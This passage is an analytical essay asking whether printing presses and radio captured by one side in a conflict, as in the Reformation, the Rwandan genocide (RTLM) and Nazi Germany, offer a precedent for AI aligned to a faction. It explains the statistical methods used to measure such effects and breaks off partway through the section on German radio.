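# Persuasion technologies captured by one side in a conflict: printing, radio and the comparison with AI

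## The argument from precedent, and how a medium's effect on violence is measured

A persuasion technology spreads messages meant to change what many people believe or do. Examples include printing presses, radio transmitters and AI systems that converse with large numbers of people. When a society splits into hostile camps, each camp has reason to want such a technology for itself, and historians and economists have studied what happened when one camp got it.

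People who worry about AI cite three of these episodes. During the sixteenth-century Reformation, Protestants and Catholics used the printing press against each other in a religious quarrel that led to war. In Germany, the Nazi government took control of radio after January 1933. In Rwanda, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station founded by hard-liners from the Hutu majority, called for the killing of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide.

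Printing, radio and AI all raise the question of whether the fault lies in the tool, its owners or the conflict. Suppose a radio transmitter carried every programme its owners wanted to everyone within range, and more people died than would have died without it. The transmitter did not malfunction. The owners had murderous aims, but they also needed listeners who were ready to act, and the conflict supplied those. According to the argument from precedent, the same could happen with AI, and a machine that does exactly what its controllers want may be dangerous for that very reason.

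### Four premises and a conclusion

A faction, in what follows, is one organised side in a conflict within or between societies, such as a confession, a party, an ethnic movement or a state. The argument then runs:

1. A faction captured the medium.
2. The medium served that faction faithfully.
3. Its service amplified the violence.
4. An AI system aligned to one faction resembles the medium in the respects that made premises 1 to 3 true.

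The conclusion is that solving the problem of aligning AI to its controller would leave this danger standing.

An AI system is aligned to a person or organisation when it reliably pursues the aims they have for it, including in situations they did not foresee. It can be aligned in this sense whether or not those aims are good for anyone else. A faction-aligned AI is aligned to one side in a conflict.

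Capture means that a faction gains control over a medium's content, whether by founding it, taking it over, licensing it or shutting opponents out. A newspaper whose editor favours one party is partisan, but no faction controls what the town reads if the editor can change his mind or readers can buy a rival paper. A faction that controls one outlet can spread its own views, while one that controls the whole medium can also silence its opponents. Hutu hard-liners controlled RTLM from its founding, but Rwanda also had a second national station and dozens of independent newspapers, though few people in the countryside could read them.

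Faithful service means that the medium carried out its controller's aims without resisting or distorting them. This premise matters because if the broadcasters had escaped their owners' control and stirred up more killing than the owners wanted, the natural lesson for AI would be to control it better. The broadcasters must have obeyed for the history to point to a danger that better control would not remove.

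A medium amplifies violence when there is more violence than there would have been if the medium had been absent or controlled by someone else. This is a weaker claim than that the medium caused the conflict. Rwanda's genocide had planners, an army and militias, and all of them would still have been there without RTLM. The two comparisons in the definition can also give different results. A station may have added little violence compared with no broadcasts at all, but a good deal compared with the same transmitter run by people urging calm.

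A medium can lead to violence through persuasion or coordination. A persuasion effect is a change in behaviour that comes from a change in the audience's beliefs or preferences, as when a listener comes to hate or fear his neighbour. A coordination effect comes from learning what others or the authorities will do or permit. The listener may hate his neighbour no more than before, but he now knows that the police will not intervene and that other men are gathering at the roadblock. The two effects overlap somewhat, since news about the police also changes beliefs, and some researchers divide them differently. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, the main statistical study of RTLM, counts the message that killers would go unpunished as part of a direct persuasion effect.

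It matters whether a medium is said to change beliefs or to increase violence, because sceptics of propaganda have a good case against the first claim and a much weaker case against the second. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) summarises research in which propaganda mainly moved people already disposed to believe it. He then gives reasons why conflict may be different. Broadcasts can tell people already inclined to violence that the authorities will not punish them, which doesn't require changing their minds. Fighting makes ethnic identity more salient, so people respond more readily to appeals to it. Once killing has begun, a listener may think it too dangerous to dismiss a warning that the other side is coming for him, even if he doubts it. A medium could therefore contribute to killing even if it were poor at changing beliefs.

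The modest form of the conclusion is that alignment to a controller is not enough for safety, because the controller may be a faction at war. A bolder form is that progress in alignment makes matters worse, because it gives factions a better instrument. The bolder form also needs evidence that a less obedient medium in the same hands would have done less harm. Statistical studies of who could receive a station do not provide this evidence, since every village within range received the same programmes from the same broadcasters. These studies bear only on amplification. Capture and obedience have to be established from documents and testimony, and how closely a transmitter resembles an AI system is a matter of judgement about which features mattered.

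### Comparing places on either side of a hill

Comparing violence in places with and without radio gives only weak evidence of radio's effect, because owners put transmitters where they expect a large and friendly audience. RTLM's main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe, in a region that was the political base of leading Hutu extremists, so any extra violence nearby might have come from the region's politics rather than the broadcasts. The comparison can also understate radio's effect. Fewer Tutsis lived in the north, where reception was better, so mobs there had fewer people to attack.

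Researchers can use terrain to address this problem. A radio signal weakens with distance, and a ridge between transmitter and receiver can block it. Two villages equally far from the mast, at similar heights and in the same district, may differ in reception only because a hilltop stands between one of them and the mast, which has nothing to do with anyone's plans for violence. Yanagizawa-Drott used this approach in Rwanda and credits Olken, who studied broadcasting in Indonesia, with the first use of a similar strategy.

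He began with the position, height and power of RTLM's two transmitters and fed them, with a digital map of the terrain, into software that radio engineers use to plan coverage. The software predicted for each square of 90 by 90 metres whether an ordinary receiver would pick up the station. From this he computed the share of each village's area with a usable signal. He then estimated an equation which, in simplified form, is

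log(h) = βr + controls + commune effect + error

where h is the number of people in a village whom the courts prosecuted for violence in the genocide, and r is the share of the village with reception, from 0 to 1. The controls include distance to the transmitter, the village's average altitude and how much its altitude varies. The commune effect absorbs whatever villages in the same commune, the next administrative level up, have in common. What remains in r is mostly the accident of intervening hills. The coefficient β gives the effect: if it were 0.10, going from no reception to full reception would go with about 10.5% more participants, because e to the power 0.10 is 1.105.

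This method assumes that the remaining variation in reception is unrelated to other causes of violence. No one can prove that assumption, but researchers can look for evidence against it. Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether reception, after the adjustments, predicted features of the villages that radio could not have changed, and found no significant relation. That test covers only recorded features, and it doesn't check the measure of violence itself. The study uses prosecutions as a proxy for participation, so if survivors or courts behaved differently in places with good reception, β would include the effect of that difference too.

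Villages that receive one station well may also receive others, or may be easier to reach in other ways, so an effect of reception may have nothing to do with incitement. To test for this, researchers map the coverage of a second, "placebo" station that did not carry the suspect content and look for the same effect. Yanagizawa-Drott used the government's Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were far less extreme than RTLM's, and found no statistically significant effect on prosecutions. This counts against the idea that any radio signal would have had the same effect as RTLM's. It is weaker evidence that incitement caused the effect, because the stations also differed in other ways. Listeners trusted RTLM and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda, which was also largely inactive in the first weeks of the killing.

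**Spillovers.** A broadcast can affect violence in places it never reaches. A man who hears it may recruit his cousins in a village without reception, so that village no longer shows what would have happened without the broadcast. If violence spreads in this way, comparing covered and uncovered villages understates the total effect. If violence in one place draws attackers away from another, or if people leave the violence to their neighbours, the comparison overstates it. Researchers can account for spillovers by measuring how many people in surrounding villages had reception and including that in the regression. Yanagizawa-Drott did so in two bands, within 10 kilometres and between 10 and 20. However, if a village's own reception is measured with error, its neighbours' reception also carries information about it, so a direct effect can look like a spillover. He calculated how large a false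 spillover such errors could produce and found it much smaller than the one he had estimated for militia violence.

The software predicts who could have listened, but not whether they did, and this gap is Danning's main criticism. He points out that most comparable studies have some direct evidence of use. Researchers who studied Serbian radio in Croatian villages surveyed residents and confirmed that many of them tuned in. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared predicted signal strength with local radio subscriptions. No listening data exist for RTLM, and in the 1991 census only 34% of households in the study's average commune owned a radio. Danning argues that without listening data, a researcher needs close knowledge of how people in the country used radio before trusting availability as a substitute.

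How much the gap between availability and listening matters depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to jam a station needs to know the signal's total effect, through whatever mixture of listening, hearsay and recruitment, so availability is the right thing to measure. If few people listened, the effect would be small. The objection is more serious when a study reports a large effect that is hard to explain given people's listening habits. There is then more reason to suspect that the hills reflect some other difference between places that affected the violence.

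### The persuasion rate

Effects on behaviour are hard to compare across studies because audiences differ in size and in how many people already agree. Economists often put results on a common scale with the persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already going to act. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a survey of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, give it as

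f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the treatment group, such as districts with a signal, and C is the control group, such as districts without one.
- yT and yC are the shares of each group who take the action in question.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group who receive the message.
- y0 is the share who would take the action if there were no message at all.

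The first fraction scales up the difference in behaviour to allow for people in T who never heard the message and people in C who did. The second allows for people who didn't need persuading. DellaVigna and Gentzkow show why these adjustments matter with the example of a mailing that raises turnout by only one percentage point. If 10% of the target group received the mailing and 80% of people were going to vote anyway, the rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

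A hypothetical example closer to the subject shows each step. Two districts have 10,000 adults each. One receives a faction's radio station, and the other lies behind a ridge that blocks most of the signal. In the first district, 60% listen and 12% join the faction's militia. In the second, 10% listen, either on visits or through a weak signal, and 10% join. The districts differ by 2 percentage points in joining and 50 in listening, so the first fraction is 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. Nobody observes y0 directly, but it can be calculated if the message works equally well on everyone: y0 = yC − eC × 0.04 = 0.10 − 0.004 = 9.6%. Then f = 0.04/(1 − 0.096), or about 4.4%, which means that between four and five of every hundred listeners who would not otherwise have joined did so because of the station.

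For scale, DellaVigna and Gentzkow compute a persuasion rate of 11.6% for Fox News's effect on the Republican vote when it arrived on American cable systems, and 7.7% for an independent Russian television station's effect on the vote for parties opposed to Putin in 1999. For turnout in New Haven, the rate is 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing and 1.0% for a mailing. These are rates for voting, which takes the voter an hour. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn against treating the rate as a constant, since it varies with the message and the audience.

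In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) describe a deeper problem with the formula. The first fraction describes only people whose exposure depends on whether the signal arrives, while the second describes the whole population. If these groups differ, f does not measure the share persuaded in any actual group. Suppose that 80 people in a town of 100 would act regardless. The signal arrives and 40 people tune in, including all 20 who were undecided. Ten of those 20 are persuaded. The formula gives (0.10/0.40) × (1/0.20) = 1.25, a persuasion rate of 125%, when the true rate among undecided listeners is 50%. The published version of the paper reports that the usual measure often overstates the causal rate.

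Jun and Lee propose reporting a range instead. The lower end is (yT − yC)/(1 − yC), which needs no data on listening. In the two invented districts it is 0.02/0.90, or 2.2%. The upper end depends on what is known about exposure. It is 52% with the listening figures above and 100% with none. The single figure of 4.4% therefore depended on assuming that everyone responds alike. Even the range assumes that the message never deters someone who would otherwise have acted. That is a strong assumption, because propaganda can backfire. Danning cites Adena and colleagues as finding that it did so among German audiences in places with little history of antisemitism.

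Despite its name, the persuasion rate also does not separate the effects of persuasion from those of coordination. A man who joins the militia because he has come to believe in its cause and a man who joins because he has learned that everyone else is joining count equally toward yT.

### From a rate to a share of the violence

The argument from precedent is about violence, so the natural quantity to measure is the share of violence that would not have happened without the medium, rather than the persuasion rate, which is about listeners. If A is the actual amount of violence and N is the amount there would have been without broadcasts, the attributable share is (A − N)/A.

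In the invented districts, 1,200 people joined the militia where the signal was strong and 1,000 behind the ridge, so A is 2,200. Without the station, 9.6% would have joined in each district, so N is 1,920. The broadcasts therefore account for 280 militiamen, or 12.7% of the total. In the district with the signal alone, they account for 240 out of 1,200, or 20%. A persuasion rate of only 4.4% can produce a fifth of the recruits because few people join militias, so a small fraction of the large reluctant majority is a big addition to the small willing minority. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) distinguishes a forward rate from a backward rate. The forward rate is the share of exposed people who were moved to act by the message, among those who would not have acted without it. The backward rate is the share of exposed people who acted because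 of the message, among all those who acted. Among listeners in the district with the signal, the backward rate is 240 out of 816, or 29%. Quoting a small forward rate as proof that propaganda was harmless, or a large backward rate as proof that it was irresistible, confuses the two.

With real data, N has to be calculated from the estimated equation. The researcher takes each village's actual count and removes the part attributable to radio under the equation. If only direct effects mattered, a village with h participants and reception r would have had h × e^(−βr) participants without the station. To account for spillovers, the researcher multiplies this by a second factor of the same kind for reception in neighbouring villages. N is the sum of the results over all villages. Because the coefficients are uncertain, Yanagizawa-Drott repeated the calculation 500 times with values drawn at random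 from the range consistent with his estimates, and scaled the results up from his sample to the country. On average, the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 of some 510,000 people prosecuted, or 9.9%.

That figure is a share of participants. Converting it to a share of deaths requires assuming that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative because there is no reliable count of deaths by village. The calculation also assumes that closing the station would have changed nothing else in Rwandan politics. He acknowledges that other political entrepreneurs might have responded to the closure. The true effect of closing RTLM would have been smaller than the estimate if they had spread the same message, and could have been larger if opponents of the killing had filled the gap first. Data on terrain and radio reception cannot show which would have happened.

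## Printing in the Reformation: partisan presses without a monopoly

Johann Gutenberg built his press in Mainz around 1450. Less than seventy years later, in October 1517, Martin Luther, a friar and university teacher at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated ninety-five theses against abuses in the Catholic Church. Printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg, Basel and Magdeburg were soon selling editions. Within forty years Luther's supporters had taken many German cities and principalities out of the Church, and Protestant and Catholic princes had fought a war.

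The Reformation fits poorly with the first premise, that a faction captured the medium. Luther's side used printing far more than its opponents did, but neither side ever controlled it. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, was divided into principalities, bishops' lands and self-governing cities, and in practice each decided what its printers could publish.

### Making, selling and copying a pamphlet

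Bagchi's *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion* describes the typical Reformation pamphlet as a booklet of about 8 inches by 6, with 16 pages or fewer. A compositor set metal type into pages and fixed them in a frame, another worker inked the type, and a screw press forced a sheet of paper onto it. The printer folded the sheets and might sew them, but he did not pay for a binding, so the title page was also the cover and often carried a woodcut. Pedlars sold the pamphlets and sometimes sang a summary of the contents. Perhaps half of all pamphlets gave no author, printer, place or date. This protected their makers and may also have been meant to suggest a large, nameless movement behind the cause.

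Texts spread mainly through reprinting. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, explains that transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so a printer who wanted to sell a Wittenberg pamphlet in his own town reset the type and printed his own copies. Authors had little control over these reprints. In 1524 Luther began marking his authorised editions with woodcut emblems that were hard to copy. By 1525 he was complaining that printers stole his work and set it so hastily, dropping some passages and moving others, that he no longer recognised it.

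Reprinting made the trade very hard to suppress, because a ruler who seized every copy in one town could not stop presses in the next from printing more. The Edict of Worms outlawed Luther's writings throughout the Empire in 1521, but printers issued 390 editions of his works in 1523, up from 275 in 1520. According to Bagchi, each authority enforced the edict against the side it disliked. Strasbourg's council, which favoured the reformers, used it against the Catholic printer Johann Grüninger, while the Catholic Duke George of Saxony used it against Lutheran printers in Leipzig and Dresden.

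Printers whom neither side would protect were in much greater danger. Hans Hergot of Nuremberg printed a pamphlet describing a society that held property in common. Luther had already pursued him for selling falsified copies of Luther's New Testament, and Duke George had him executed in 1527. The Empire's authorities could silence a printer when Protestants and Catholics both wanted it, but the two sides seldom agreed on whom to silence.

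### The imbalance in output

Charts in the University of Oregon's *The Media Revolution and Reformation* show that German publishing of all kinds rose sharply in 1517 and 1518, stayed high until 1525 and then fell steeply. Pamphlets far outnumbered books in these years, and most dealt with the religious controversy, usually on Luther's side. The number of German-language editions quadrupled between 1518 and 1520 and almost doubled again by 1524. Bagchi reports one estimate of about 6 million copies in total for the early 1520s, or one for every two inhabitants of the Empire.

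Between 1518 and 1525, printers issued or reissued Luther's German works 1,465 times. Seventeen other leading reformers, including Zwingli, Melanchthon and Karlstadt, had 803 printings between them, so Luther accounts for about 65% of the eighteen reformers' printings. *Western Christendom Disrupted* (2013), a chapter by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, cites A. G. Dickens's estimate that Luther's first thirty publications had sold well over 300,000 copies by 1520.

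These figures probably exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. Historians estimate output from the copies that survive in libraries, and collectors tended to keep works by famous authors, so a pamphlet by Luther was more likely to survive than one by an obscure friar who attacked him.

The Catholic Church had been one of the printers' best early customers, ordering indulgences, papal bulls, liturgical books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Emperor Maximilian I's publicists had used broadsheets against the German princes, and in 1495 they presented a two-headed baby as a good omen for his dynasty, whose emblem was a double-headed eagle. But in their replies to Luther, his opponents relied much more than his supporters did on treatises and disputations written for scholars. Of 94 German laymen and laywomen who published propaganda pamphlets between 1519 and 1530, only three were identifiably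 Catholic.

Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, compare printing in cities that became Protestant with printing in cities that stayed Catholic. In the first decade after 1517, the output of religious works in the vernacular rose by 50% in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. Catholic cities caught up slowly, and by 1558–77 their output of these works was more than 50% above its level before the Reformation. During the first two decades, the increase was larger in Catholic cities near a Protestant city. This is consistent with Catholics answering their rivals, although some of what printers in Catholic cities published may have been sympathetic to reform.

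### Leipzig under Duke George

Two branches of Saxony's ruling family divided the country between them in 1485. Wittenberg belonged to the Elector Frederick, who protected Luther. Leipzig, about 65 kilometres away, belonged to Frederick's cousin Duke George, who detested Luther. Leipzig was one of the main centres of German printing, and its printers profited from Luther's early works until George stopped them.

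In 1524 the printers complained to the duke through the city council that the ban was ruining them. They could not print or sell the new works from Wittenberg, which customers wanted, and they could hardly give away their large stock of Catholic works.

Leipzig's presses were partisan both before and after George's ban. Before it, printers produced Lutheran pamphlets because people bought them. Anyone could print a Catholic reply, but readers were free to ignore it. Demand can make a medium as one-sided as a ban can, without anybody controlling it. After the ban, printers worked for the Catholic side because George left them no choice. This was capture in the sense defined in the first section, since he shut his opponents out.

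Demand also meant that many printers belonged to neither party. Johann Weissenberger in Landshut, Ulrich Morhart in Tübingen and Valentin Schumann in Leipzig printed pamphlets for both sides. Others, such as the Catholic Peter Quentel in Cologne, worked from conviction.

George could control printing only within his duchy. Readers there could still get pamphlets from Wittenberg, and printers elsewhere took the business his own had lost. When he died in 1539, his brother Henry succeeded him and introduced the Reformation, and Leipzig's printers switched sides too. The first premise therefore holds for particular territories at particular times, but not for the Empire as a whole. In Leipzig, the faction that captured the press was also losing the contest for readers.

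### Did a press make a city Protestant?

Rubin asks how much more likely a city was to become Protestant if it had at least one press by 1500. He records the religion of cities across central and western Europe in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

In the raw figures, cities with a press were if anything less likely to become Protestant than those without one. This comparison is misleading because of where printers settled. They went where there were customers, including large commercial towns, university towns and bishops' seats. Bishops' seats were slow to leave the Church, so the bishop's influence against the Reformation can look like an effect of the press.

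Rubin therefore uses each city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a city had a press but has no other connection with its later religion. It does the same work as the hills in the Rwandan study. The early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and partners, and the alloys for casting type remained a secret within a small group, so printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles. The calculation has two stages, which in simplified form are

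press = a + b × distance from Mainz + controls + error

P(Protestant) = Φ(c + d × predicted press + controls)

The first stage predicts whether a city had a press by 1500. The second uses that prediction in place of whether the city actually had one. P is the probability that the city was Protestant in a given year, and Φ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The controls include population, access to water, self-government, universities, bishops, region, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform. The table gives the estimated effect of a press, in percentage points.

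| Method | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | no significant effect | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Distance from Mainz as instrument | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |

The instrumental-variable estimates are very large. An effect of 52.1 points would raise a city's chance of being Protestant in 1530 from 20% to about 72%. Rubin reads the decline in the effect over the century as a sign that presses mattered most for the first spread of the Reformation, and that politics, the wider availability of printing and the Catholic revival mattered more later.

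Without distance from Mainz as an instrument, however, Rubin finds no significant effect of the press in 1530, when it should have mattered most. The conclusion that printing drove the early Reformation therefore depends entirely on the claim that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. Rubin has some evidence for this claim, since with his controls in place, distance from Mainz does not predict which cities had bishops or self-government before printing, or which grew faster. The powerful archbishop of Mainz could have influenced nearby cities, but he would presumably have kept them Catholic, which would make the true effect of printing larger than the estimate.

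The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Rubin's earlier draft put it at 19 percentage points by 1560 within the Empire. A 2011 version of *Printing and Protestants* gave 57.4 points by 1600, but for cities within 10 miles of a press. The published version, Rubin (2014), reports a minimum of 29 points by 1600. The estimates also mostly describe smaller towns that got a press because Mainz was near. They use distance from Mainz as an instrument, which captures the effect only in cities where that distance affected whether they had a press, and large trading cities would have had one anyway.

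The study records whether a city had a press seventeen years before Luther's theses, when much of the printers' work was for the Church. It does not record who controlled the press later or what it printed. In his one rough comparison using pamphlets, Rubin found that 43% of the German-speaking cities that had produced a religious pamphlet before 1530 became Protestant by that year, against 30% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and it had almost vanished by 1600. His results also fit two explanations. Presses may have supplied cheap Lutheran tracts, or, as Eisenstein suggested, decades of printing may have changed city life in ways that made the middle classes readier to challenge the Church.

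### Competition and Protestant content

In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) study what presses printed, using records of over 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe between 1450 and 1600. Most authors' beliefs are unknown, so they trained a statistical model on the language of known Protestant and Catholic authors and used it to classify the rest. They counted the printing firms in each city just before the Reformation and measured how much Protestant material the city produced afterwards.

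Of more than 190 cities and towns, 55 had printing before 1517, and the median number of firms in those 55 was two. Each additional firm was associated with about 20% more Protestant content. The largest difference was between cities with two or three firms and cities with one or none.

The likely reason is that a sole printer depended on the city council for official work, and councils were mostly hostile to the reformers at first. In a city with several firms, one usually held the council's contract and the others had less to lose. A newcomer could also use religion to set his products apart from an established rival's. Consistent with this explanation, the known city printers were not among the Reformation's early supporters.

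Competition among printers might be linked to Protestant content only because lively cities attracted both printers and new religious ideas. To address this, Dittmar and Seabold use the deaths of master printers, whose timing had nothing to do with a city's interest in Luther. These deaths tended to increase competition by breaking up agreements among established firms and letting new ones in. Competition that arose this way was also associated with more Protestant content. The test still assumes that a death affected religious printing only by changing the competition, and it relies on a small number of cities. Dittmar and Seabold report the same relationship in a later version, *New media and competition* (2019).

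The study's second outcome is whether a city passed a Reformation law. From the 1520s, reformers who gained power in a city passed laws that reorganised worship, poor relief and schooling. Competition among printers before 1517 strongly predicted whether a city under a feudal lord would pass such a law, but the relationship was fairly weak in the free cities, which governed themselves. Dittmar and Seabold conclude that competition mattered most where the authorities had the greatest power to obstruct change.

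The Reformation is an awkward precedent for warnings about AI in one faction's hands, because the more successful faction benefited from open markets. In the 2015 study, the Protestant side gained most in print where nobody had captured the presses, and a local monopoly held it back. Protecting competition would have prevented capture without preventing one-sided propaganda.

Printing may have changed behaviour by helping people coordinate as much as by persuading them. Citizens who wanted reform faced a free-rider problem, since each would share in the benefits but had reason to let others take the risk of defying the council. Dittmar and Seabold argue that reformers used the press to overcome this problem. A pamphlet that seemed to come from many people could embolden readers who already agreed with it.

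### "Justification by print alone"

The historian Bernd Moeller summed up the case for printing as "without printing, no Reformation". Dickens thought the press indispensable but mocked cruder versions of this view as "Justification by Print Alone", a play on Luther's doctrine of justification by faith alone. An estimated 5% to 10% of people in the Empire could read, and perhaps only 30% even in the cities. Robert Scribner, who studied popular propaganda, argued that most people must have heard about the new faith rather than read about it, through sermons, conversations, plays and songs.

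Defenders of print's importance reply that people could learn what was in a pamphlet without reading it. Many pamphlets were sermons or read like them, and men reportedly preached out of books in the taverns of Basel. Woodcuts also carried part of the message, although some make little sense without the text. Andrew Pettegree, a historian of the book, doubts that reading aloud was common, because literate and illiterate people kept a social distance. He also points out that people bought books they could not read, and gives the example of a baker in Ghent who took a work by Luther to a local cleric to have it read to him.

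A stronger reply is that the pamphlets' readers included preachers. In Rubin's account, a small group of educated priests and scholars usually brought the Reformation to a city, and most of them had a pulpit. A pamphlet that converted one preacher could reach a congregation of several hundred who never saw it. That would be a spillover in the sense used for radio, so low literacy alone does not show that printing had little effect. But with few readers, printing needed preachers, and a study that compares cities with and without presses cannot separate the effects of printing and preaching.

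Politics limited the effect of both. Princes and city councils decided which services a church could hold, and some had their own reasons to break with Rome, including the chance to take Church property. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most princes of the Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Cologne stayed Catholic, although it had been one of the Empire's leading printing cities throughout the late fifteenth century.

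The authorities at the time thought that print was powerful. Johann Cochlaeus, one of Luther's Catholic opponents, warned that a heretical book could corrupt an unwary reader fifty years after its publication. His warning is evidence of Catholic fears, but not of the pamphlets' actual effects. Later writers had their own reasons for believing in print's power. Bagchi notes that scholars in Nazi Germany treated Luther's command of print as a forerunner of Hitler's command of radio and newsreels, so the comparison between the Reformation press and broadcasting began partly as praise.

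### From religious change to killing

Rubin measures a city's religion, and Dittmar and Seabold measure printed content and church law. None of these outcomes shows how much killing there was, and more Protestants did not necessarily mean more bloodshed. A city that adopted the Reformation as a whole might be more peaceful than one that was evenly divided, so printing could have reduced local fighting if it sped up the change. The urban movements that Dittmar and Seabold describe used civil disobedience, marches, preaching and street theatre.

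Printing could also have led to violence by provoking the other side. In the Low Countries the Habsburg rulers burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555. Any pamphlets that won converts there would have exposed them to this persecution without inciting anyone to kill. In Rwanda, by contrast, the broadcasters' own audience did the killing.

Much of the content was abusive. Illustrators drew Luther's opponents as animals, with Johann Eck as a sow, Thomas Murner as a tomcat and Hieronymus Emser as a goat. But Hans-Joachim Köhler examined the title-page pictures of 519 pamphlets from 1501 to 1530 and classed only 16% as polemical, while more than 40% helped to explain the contents.

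The Peasants' War of 1524–25, which spread across much of southern and central Germany, is the clearest case for a link between pamphlets and bloodshed. Early in 1525, rebels in Upper Swabia drew up the Twelve Articles, which cited the Bible in support of demands including the right to choose their own pastors and an end to serfdom. Printers in many towns reissued the Articles within weeks. This gave scattered bands of peasants a common programme and let each know that others were making the same demands, which is a coordination effect. The printed Articles cannot have started the revolt, which had begun the year before, but they may have helped it spread.

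In April 1525 Luther blamed both sides in the Peasants' War and urged a settlement. In May he published *Against the Murderous, Thieving Hordes of Peasants*, which told the princes to cut the rebels down without mercy. The princes did so, and estimates of the dead run as high as 100,000. But their armies were already in the field and broke the main rebel force in Thuringia in mid-May, before most readers could have seen the tract. Luther may have eased some consciences, but he can't have had much influence on the decision to fight.

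The Peasants' War is stronger evidence against the second premise, faithful service, than for it. The peasants took up the reformers' appeal to scripture and used the same presses to spread demands that Luther rejected. Luther was by far the best-selling author in Germany, but he could not stop them. Printers worked for anyone who could pay or whose writing was likely to sell. If printing made the war worse, it did so partly because Luther could not control it, so the war cannot support a warning about technologies that obey the side using them.

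Pamphlet output fell steeply in the year the peasants were defeated. Authorities feared agitation more after the revolt, and the public may also have tired of the controversy. Violence between the confessions did not rise and fall with the volume of print, since Protestant and Catholic princes first fought a large-scale war in 1546, two decades after the peak. This is weak evidence against the idea that print amplified the conflict, because pamphlets from the 1520s had created the parties that later fought, and Cochlaeus would have said that the books were still having an effect.

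The French Wars of Religion fit the argument more closely, because one faction controlled a city's presses and used them to justify killing the king, who was later assassinated. The Catholic League, a militant party, took control of Paris in 1588. That December, King Henry III had its leader, the Duke of Guise, murdered. Parisian printers then produced many pamphlets calling the king a tyrant whom his subjects had the right to resist or kill, and in August 1589 a young friar stabbed him to death.

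Even so, the League held only part of the country, and the king's printers moved to Tours and answered its pamphlets from there. Preachers in Paris were making the same case as the pamphlets, so the friar could have heard it without reading one. The wars had begun in 1562, and the worst massacre, on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572, came sixteen years before the League took Paris.

Printing may also have contributed to killing without helping either side in the religious conflict. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for witch-hunters from the 1480s, was reprinted at intervals for nearly two centuries, and both Protestant and Catholic courts executed people for witchcraft. The worst persecutions came about a hundred years after the first edition, so the manual was at most one cause among several. If printing did contribute, it would have done so by spreading ideas about witchcraft among judges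 and clergy on both sides, rather than because one faction had captured it.

The Hussite Wars show that a religious revolt could become a long war without printing. The Council of Constance had the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus burned in 1415. His followers took up arms in 1419 and defeated several crusading armies before the main fighting ended in 1434, some sixteen years before Gutenberg's press. They spread their ideas through preaching, songs and manuscripts. Dickens contrasted Lutheranism with the Wycliffite and Waldensian heresies, which had no presses and never achieved anything comparable. The Hussites won control of most of Bohemia without presses, though their movement did not spread across Europe as Luther's did.

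The Hussite example shows that religious war did not require printing, but it does not show whether printing made later wars larger or bloodier, as the third premise claims. Testing that claim would require records of killing by place, like those from the Rwandan courts, and differences in access to print that were unrelated to local quarrels. Distance from Mainz might provide those differences for the 1520s, but a count of Protestant cities cannot replace records of killing. The evidence here strongly suggests that printing helped the Reformation spread, but it provides no estimate of how many people died as a result.

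## German radio before and after January 1933: one medium in opposing hands

Regular radio broadcasting began in Germany in 1923, four years after the founding of the Weimar Republic, the country's first parliamentary democracy. From 1929 the Republic's governments used radio against the Nazi party, and after 30 January 1933 the Nazis used the same transmitters for themselves. Because the equipment and most of the audience stayed the same while the political content reversed, Germany is a better case than Reformation Europe for separating the effect of a technology from the effect of who controls it.

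### How the state came to control radio

In 1923 and 1924 the Reichspost, the state postal company, joined with private investors to create nine regional broadcasting companies. They broadcast concerts, plays, poetry, lectures, sport and weather, and their local news was mostly limited to matters such as retail prices. Rules adopted in 1926 required broadcasting to serve no party. Stations had to take their political news from a single agency majority-owned by the state, and a supervisory committee in each region could stop a political broadcast. The Reichspost also acquired a majority stake in the national company that oversaw the regional ones.

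The rules were meant to keep party politics off the air, but they also enabled the government of the day to broadcast its own. When German nationalists organised a referendum in 1929 on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles, the government responded that year by introducing political news slanted in its favour, according to Adena and colleagues. Parties other than the Nazis and the Communists could broadcast, and news analysis programmes always took a pro-democratic line. This was capture in the sense used for Leipzig under Duke George, even though the excluded parties wanted to abolish democracy.

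Radio's pro-Weimar slant became less clear in 1932. That June President Paul von Hindenburg appointed a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, a conservative who wanted a more authoritarian state. Papen's government required the stations to carry government programmes and removed the private shareholders, which left broadcasting wholly in public ownership. It also allowed parties other than the Communists some airtime before the July election, and on 14 June the Nazi leader Gregor Strasser gave a radio talk on his party's idea of the state. "Pro-Weimar" therefore describes the broadcasts before the election of September 1930 better than those before the two elections of 1932.

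Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and control of radio came with the office. Hitler's predecessors had already built the network and bought out its owners. Within days he was speaking to the whole country from the studios, and the stations carried his campaign for the election of 5 March. The Nazis soon purged the staff, but they kept the transmitters, the news service and the central chain of command.

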